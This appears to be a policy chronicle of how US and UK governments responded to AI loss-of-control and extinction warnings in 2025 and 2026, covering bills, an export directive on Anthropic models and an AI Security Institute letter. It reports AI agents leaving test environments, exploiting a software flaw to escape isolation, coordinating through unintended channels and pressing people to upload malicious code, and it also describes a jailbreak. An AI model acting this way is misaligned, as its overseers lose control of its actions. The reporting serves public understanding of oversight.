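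Hawley and Blumenthal put loss of control near the centre of their bill, whereas Romney's bill of December 2024 would have barred officials from requiring tests for anything except weapons and cyberattacks. Their definition of loss of control included systems that break their operators' rules, pursue goals nobody intended or subvert attempts to shut them down. The bill would also have required the energy secretary to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalisation. No other sponsors of a federal bill in 2025 took the extinction argument so literally. Congress did not pass their bill that year.

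### Britain, China and the United Nations

In July 2025 the British government published an analysis of 26 chronic risks, including AI. It covered AI at greater length than the short entry in the 2023 *National Risk Register*, but officials again did not score AI for likelihood and impact, so they could discuss its long-term dangers without deciding how probable they were. The government still had not published the bill on powerful models that it had promised a year earlier.

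At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China also published a 13-point plan for global governance, which called for shared methods of testing AI and for helping poorer countries to build their own systems. The plan placed no limits on Chinese developers, but it let China present itself as the cooperative power while Washington spoke of dominance.

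The revised Chinese safety framework, published in September, was more explicit about the danger. It made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and referred to losses of control that could threaten human survival, but it was still only guidance.

On 26 August the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel its members had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Forty experts, who would not represent their governments, would publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments would discuss the summary at annual meetings, beginning in Geneva in 2026. The panel could not recommend particular policies or study military AI. It would give countries without frontier developers a source of evidence independent of American and British institutes, but governments could ignore its findings.

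### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

On 22 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" for AI. The signatories included Bengio, several former heads of state and a number of Nobel laureates, Hinton among them. Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, which set no task or deadline, the appeal asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. Its examples included AI controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission.

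Two days later Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. He did not name the red-lines appeal, but an enforceable agreement would have required much of what he rejected.

The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October, with a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories' reasons ranged from unemployment and loss of freedom to "even potential human extinction". Hinton and Bengio signed again. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, which made it hard to dismiss the demand as the view of one party.

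A ban would be difficult to write. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a company might build it while trying to build something less capable, so a law would probably have to restrict large training runs or AI that improves itself. The statement left those choices to governments, and none adopted the ban in 2025.

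## The United States in 2026

The Trump administration spent 2025 opposing AI regulation but continued the government's own testing of dangerous models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited companies to show their newest models to the government and ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials presented the order and the licence requirement as protection against hackers and foreign spies. When AI researchers warned in September that the technology might kill everyone within a decade, Trump replied that he had no such concerns.

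### The June order

Trump nearly signed an almost identical draft of the AI executive order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

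The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities from cyberattacks. To review new models, agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The partners can use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

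Every part of the framework is optional for companies. Trump added that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials had 60 days to design the framework, and one of them later confirmed that it was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

Biden's order, since revoked, selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, which Governor Newsom and others considered a crude measure of danger. Trump's order selects them by what they can do, which is an improvement if the tests are good. But the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot judge them, and they measure only cyber capabilities. Biden's definition also included models that might help make biological weapons or evade human control. Under Trump's order, a model that was excellent at deceiving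 its operators would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

### The restrictions on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend software against attack.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people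 could use.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

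Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It gave the same problems to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave foreign spies nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and Anthropic was reasonable to argue that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

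The company nonetheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News (2026)), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" was surprising because the administration had disclaimed any power of preclearance four weeks earlier.

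Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with the government's testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for official research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to give the government a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6 (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Both companies were doing roughly what the June order had invited them to do, but they now knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

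Anthropic began drafting common criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. It proposed scoring each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. All four criteria concern human attackers, so they would not help officials judge a model that did something dangerous by itself.

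### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the department tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter "unprecedented" because it covered foreigners everywhere and applied to models that had faced no export controls before.

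Nobody had shipped anything, but the regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under the government's apparent theory, letting a French tourist in Chicago use Fable 5, even for an everyday question, would count as exporting controlled technology to France.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the export rules considerably. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the tourist sees only the model's answer, not its weights or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

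The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access does leak some of the technology. But the regulations already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation is laborious too, so it is hard to see why the rule should treat access to a model differently.

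In his letter, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to every foreign national. On 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had of an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, and whether his department had followed the required consultation process. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later.

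Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department might have no tool except private, one-off orders, which leave everyone else unsure what the threat is. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

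The episode bears on how much governments need extinction warnings to act. Under SB 1047, California would have needed evidence of an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm to keep a model off the market. The Trump administration kept one off the market using a theory about espionage and a disputed reading of export law, faster than any process in the bill would have allowed.

### Agents outside their test environments

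Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems without permission. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) described the agents as acting in "aggressive rogue AI swarms". OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and added monitoring. Both companies slowed or paused some development, then resumed once they had new safeguards.

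These incidents gave politicians what earlier warnings had lacked, actual examples of a mild, accidental loss of control at two leading developers. They fit the Commerce Department's 2025 instruction to its testing centre, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Anthropic described the mechanism in a passage that Scribner quotes: more capable models make fewer mistakes but find unexpected routes to a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

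The incidents are much weaker evidence for extinction. They show that a capable agent can get past its developer's precautions and do damage that nobody asked for, but not that it would seek power or fight to keep it, and the companies were able to resume work afterwards. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this is probably closest to "deviation", the mildest kind of loss of control. People who accept the extinction argument would answer that agents become harder to contain as they improve, so the mild cases are the only ones anyone can safely learn from.

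Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers. That suits cases where a criminal directs the agent, but it is much less clear what prosecutors should do about a company whose agent breaks in during a test.

By 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill ready that would require developers of powerful AI models to build in a way to shut them down. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response to the "unprecedented" incident. Lieu aimed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

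The bill would give the government a stronger legal basis for stopping a model than export law does. It would also address the right danger, since export controls govern who receives a technology and do little to regulate how a company tests an agent in its own laboratory. But a shutdown order works only on copies that the developer still controls, as California's legislators recognised in 2024.

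At the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in AI capability. Scribner calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the second week of September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said AI developers "earnestly believe" that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

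Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023 statement, told the BBC that a figure of 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable".

Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, not a measurement, but it differed from the 2023 warning in two respects. The 2023 statement contained neither a number nor a date, so a politician could agree with it and still treat extinction as a problem for the distant future. Hubinger was also describing his current employer's products. Coxon gave up his job over the risk, which makes it harder to apply to him the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to advertise their own power.

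### The first replies from Congress

Politicians from both parties responded within days, mostly by proposing discussions. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called on senators to meet to discuss the danger. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". The House was in recess that week, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, for a special session on AI.

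Ted Cruz had more power to act because he chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department. Asked about the warnings on a television talk show, he pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". He was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks attributed the bill largely to Coxon's resignation. That may overstate Coxon's influence. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), so the resignation probably revived an old project.

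Johnson thought the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and he opposed any moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". He said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so, and that they didn't need the government to tell them to. But the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma, since none of them could make the others stop.

### Trump's replies

When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried instead about losing the race to develop AI, which he thought would leave the country "in a very bad position". He estimated that the United States was about a year ahead of China, which he considered a large lead. He was due to meet Xi Jinping later that month.

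On 14 September he wrote on social media of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", while insisting that he was not playing down the risk (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)). Roll Call reports that he also called the issue a "hoax". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

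Those posts contain two arguments. The first is about China, and Trump's own figure weakens it. If the lead really is a year, a 30-day review of each major model would use up at most about a twelfth of it, and less if developers kept working during the review. But a long moratorium could eliminate the whole lead unless China stopped too.

The second argument, that the government already has enough power, is stronger than it sounds. In June Lutnick had shown that a determined administration could remove a model from the market without a new law. However, his legal authority was doubtful, and he had used it in response to a jailbreak, not an escaped agent. This safeguard also works only if the president sees a danger, and Trump had just said that he saw none.

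Several Republicans did not share Trump's view. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator, objected to the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could put some of the results into law. Sam Altman also sounded more worried than Trump, saying on the day of the president's posts that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace of development.

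### The bills and where they stood

By mid-September Congress had plenty of proposals and no agreed plan. The table shows the main ones.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years | Had not reached the House floor |
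| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control | No date for a vote |
| House kill-switch bill | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a means of shutdown; let Homeland Security order its use | Had not reached the House floor |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Sen. John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch | Kennedy planned to introduce it on 16 September |
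| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Sens. John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) and Ted Cruz (R) | Details unpublished | Under negotiation |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) | Prohibit its development | No date for a vote |

Scribner lists three more proposals that Congress was considering on 9 September: the AI Guardrails Act, a Senate bill; the Secure AI Development Act, part of a plan from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat; and the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill about the security of AI agents.

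The Frontier Act was the broadest of these bills and the most disputed. Its safety frameworks resemble those that California already requires under SB 53, and Trahan's office had also described emergency powers for the commerce secretary. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to be in charge of AI safety so that the work would be "out in the open", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". The latter phrase fairly describes the June order, under which the NSA decides in secret which models matter.

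In exchange, the states would lose their power to regulate AI development for three years. The override would probably cover SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Some Democrats disliked the override, although House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and she also wanted independent testing.

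Whether it is worth replacing state laws with a single national rule depends on what would happen otherwise. A national rule would cover developers in every state, but a weak one would also remove the only American laws that already require companies to plan for a model evading their control.

Hawley argued for his bill in more modest terms than its text, which includes a provision on nationalising superintelligence. He said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". This was a practical argument after June, when Anthropic lost its main products for more than two weeks over a concern that the government's letter did not explain in detail. A company in that position might prefer a compulsory test with published rules.

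Sanders's position is the only one in the table that follows directly from the extinction warning. The others would be worth adopting even if AI could do nothing worse than disable a power grid, so their sponsors could recruit colleagues who thought extinction absurd. A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who does not believe that superintelligence is both possible and extremely dangerous. Sanders nevertheless found an unlikely ally in Steve Bannon, and on 15 September both took part in the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington.

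Support from both parties did not produce votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the proposals from Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley to advance. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no solution that would get a vote and mentioned the crowded calendar before the November elections. Thune was unsure whether his own bill would gain "any traction". Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the warnings.

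Over the summer, House committees approved 11 AI bills, one of which would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as Romney's did two years earlier.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

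On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would be "evolving", so they could rise, and the companies would adopt shared safety standards, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'*.

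The proposal resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, except that the laboratories would all follow the same limits instead of each choosing its own. Shared limits could ease the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Johnson had recommended something similar in September.

But a private agreement binds only those who join it. A company that refused to sign, or signed and then cheated, could overtake the rest, and the others would have no regulator to complain to. The companies would also need a way to measure how far a model exceeds human ability and to check one another's results without revealing commercial secrets. Governments are better placed to solve both problems because they can compel disclosure and punish false reports. In July OpenAI had supported asking governments to coordinate a slowdown, and by November its leaders were asking competitors to coordinate one.

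## The United Kingdom in 2026

On 7 September 2026 Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that existing security practices would almost certainly have stopped AI agents from leaving their test environments that summer. Twelve weeks later Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways nobody could guarantee to control. Within days Narayan said he was worried about human extinction. Despite this sharp change in language, the government had placed no new legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

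### The September statement

Narayan had been a junior technology minister since September 2025. Burnham promoted him on 20 July, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, and gave him a seat at the cabinet table.

His written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), covered the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and another at Britain's AI Security Institute. In each case an agent had a task, usually some rules, and hours or days to work with little supervision. Agents got around technical controls and reached real systems that were meant to be off limits. One exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some also tried to get people to do things for them, such as upload malicious code.

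Narayan gave several reasons for calm. All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Operators had told some models that they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. He concluded that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

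The institute's own case makes that conclusion look too confident. Its incident happened on 28 July, during a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. According to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute thought active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented it. The institute moved to monitor its tests in real time only after the incident. If the government's specialists in dangerous models had not been following best practice, other laboratories may not have been either. Narayan himself noted that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cybersecurity standards, so compliance with existing standards had not been enough.

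He wrote that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to secure and control them, "this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of more than fivefold a year. The newest models were ahead of that trend. The statement did not mention extinction.

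In December 2025, he had already acknowledged "novel risks that emerge from models behaving in unintended ways" when answering a written question about AI that evades human control, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

Most of the spending he listed in September was for cyber defence. The government had committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. Another £210 million would protect public services from cyberattacks, and £90 million over three years would protect the wider economy. Ministers would also consider whether cybersecurity rules and guidance should cover autonomous AI more fully. Only the response team was designed specifically for the kind of incident Narayan had described, and it would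 start work after one had occurred.

### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

The warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger came in the same week. In reply, the government pointed to the institute, which had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and argued that "no country can tackle [the risks] alone" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

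More than 70 MPs and peers wanted a stronger answer and asked Burnham to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit artificial superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that this was not the right approach, but that ministers were exploring other interventions for the future, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. The bill will probably not become law, because backbenchers' bills rarely pass against the government's wishes and the signatories made up only about 5% of the two Houses.

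Like the ban that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025, this one would be hard to write because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A ban on AI that does AI research would most directly address the worry about recursive self-improvement, but the leading companies already use AI this way every day, so legislators would have to decide how much to allow.

The government's point about borders is a fair objection to a purely British ban, because although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic are American and could continue their work in the United States. It is a weaker objection to a law that would take effect once other countries passed similar ones. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills with the same aim in both Britain and the United States, though neither had government support.

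### Narayan's doubts

At the Labour Party's annual conference in late September, a journalist asked Narayan about Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He replied that when people inside the AI labs are very worried, "you have to take that seriously", and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was more concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential question were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

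This objection is common and reasonable. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument has six steps, and anyone who doubts several of them should doubt the conclusion even more. But the risk can still be substantial. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. That is close to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the next decade, and few governments would ignore a 12% chance of any other disaster on that scale.

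Narayan sounded more worried in his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He told his audience that they were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The government had declined to ban superintelligence a month earlier. He wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge", and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

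Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical experts. Unlike the 1833 inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, the institute can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

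### The institute's letter

In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, and forced some of its services offline. On 28 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of AI progress. The next day he received a four-page letter, which his office published on 30 November as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

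Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote it. They told Burnham that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that the resulting harm might be significant (Self (2026), in *Burnham*).

In September, Narayan had described the same danger in nearly the same words, but as something that might follow if capabilities outran control. De Zoete and Burnikell now thought capabilities might be on course to outrun control, though they described the harm no more strongly than he had.

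Their main reason was that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives two of their examples. OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work. Both figures are self-reported, and neither directly measures acceleration. OpenAI's figure shows how heavily it used its agents, but not how useful their work was. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The figures show that AI has a large part in building AI, but they don't show that people will soon have no part in it.

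They also wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Researchers outside government had argued this for years, but no British prime minister had published it as official advice before. The institute had thus accepted two important parts of the extinction argument, that AI might soon build its own successors and that nobody can yet guarantee such systems' goals, without committing itself to the conclusion.

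### Burnham at the Liaison Committee

The same afternoon, Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He told them that the world was at a "tipping point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm" (ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He also said that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

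He wanted international agreement on four principles, or guardrails, which his office set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
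- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail addresses loss of control, a problem that the institute had just told Burnham nobody knows how to solve. No developer could meet the guardrail if it were read literally. It could still be useful if governments turned it into a rule about what developers must do in the meantime, such as limiting how much AI research they automate until people can check the results. Burnham did not propose such a limit.

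The next two principles are much easier to carry out, and California and the EU have already made parts of them law. Britain was asking the world to accept principles it had not written into its own law.

Burnham hoped that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, and would offer its expertise to other countries. That expertise is probably Britain's best asset in the negotiations. According to ABC News, the institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives.

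G20 leaders would not sign the compact until their summit in November 2027, and Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait that long. If the trend Narayan reported in September continues, the cyber tasks that models can complete will be more than five times longer by the summit. The compact would be a political promise, like the Bletchley Declaration, unless governments made it binding.

At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office said the committee would "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so it would have to pursue growth as well as safety. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier models, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not break down the new money by purpose, so it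 does not show how much would go towards keeping AI under control.

### What is binding and what is not

Most of Burnham's firmer measures concerned the attack on the welfare department, which he said AI tools had enabled. He had ordered an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences, and a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The government would also pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not cover government services, including those of the welfare department. Ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to review whether to include such services.

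| Measure | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules on the use of AI | In force | Mostly the organisations that use AI |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet passed | Essential services, data centres and IT providers |
| Budget money for AI testing and cyber defence | Announced | Government bodies |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced | Ministers |
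| International standards from the institute | Promised for discussion | Nobody, until governments or companies adopt them |
| Manchester Compact | Aim for November 2027 | G20 governments, as a political promise |
| Law on the most powerful models | Promised in July 2024 | Developers |
| Ban on superintelligence | Backbench bill; government opposed | Developers |

The two measures that would directly bind developers of powerful models are at the bottom of the table, and the government was not advancing either. The cyber bill might limit the damage if an agent attacked a hospital, but it does not cover how a company trains or tests that agent.

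### A minister worried about extinction

By 2 December Narayan had gone further than Burnham. He "suggested he is worried" that AI could lead to human extinction, according to the Press Association report by Lynch (2026), *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Powell (2026), in *Ai Apocalypse*, quotes him as telling Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about this. Powell's account is second-hand and the Press Association's wording is more cautious, so the phrase "incredibly worried" is weak evidence of exactly what he thinks.

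The remark may be consistent with what he said in September, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. But in September he gave the length of the argument as his reason for concentrating on other risks, and nine weeks later he was willing to discuss extinction as a worry in its own right. The most obvious explanation for the change is the institute's letter.

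A minister's remark doesn't commit the government to anything, but the government could give the concern more weight by assessing it formally. In February Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had asked ministers whether the next *National Risk Register* would include loss of control of AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Including it would require officials to commit to a view that they could defend to other departments.

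People who consider the warnings alarmist have more influence over the compact than over British policy. President Trump had already dismissed the warnings, and the White House had told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, according to Ahmed. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could stop the compact or make it as vague as the vaguest text from Seoul. Britain could still seek an agreement among willing countries, but without the United States it would leave out most of the leading developers.

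In Britain, the louder complaint was that the government was doing too little. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a statutory system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The committee was concerned with human rights, so its criticism does not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government with that ambition that was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

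### The law promised in 2024

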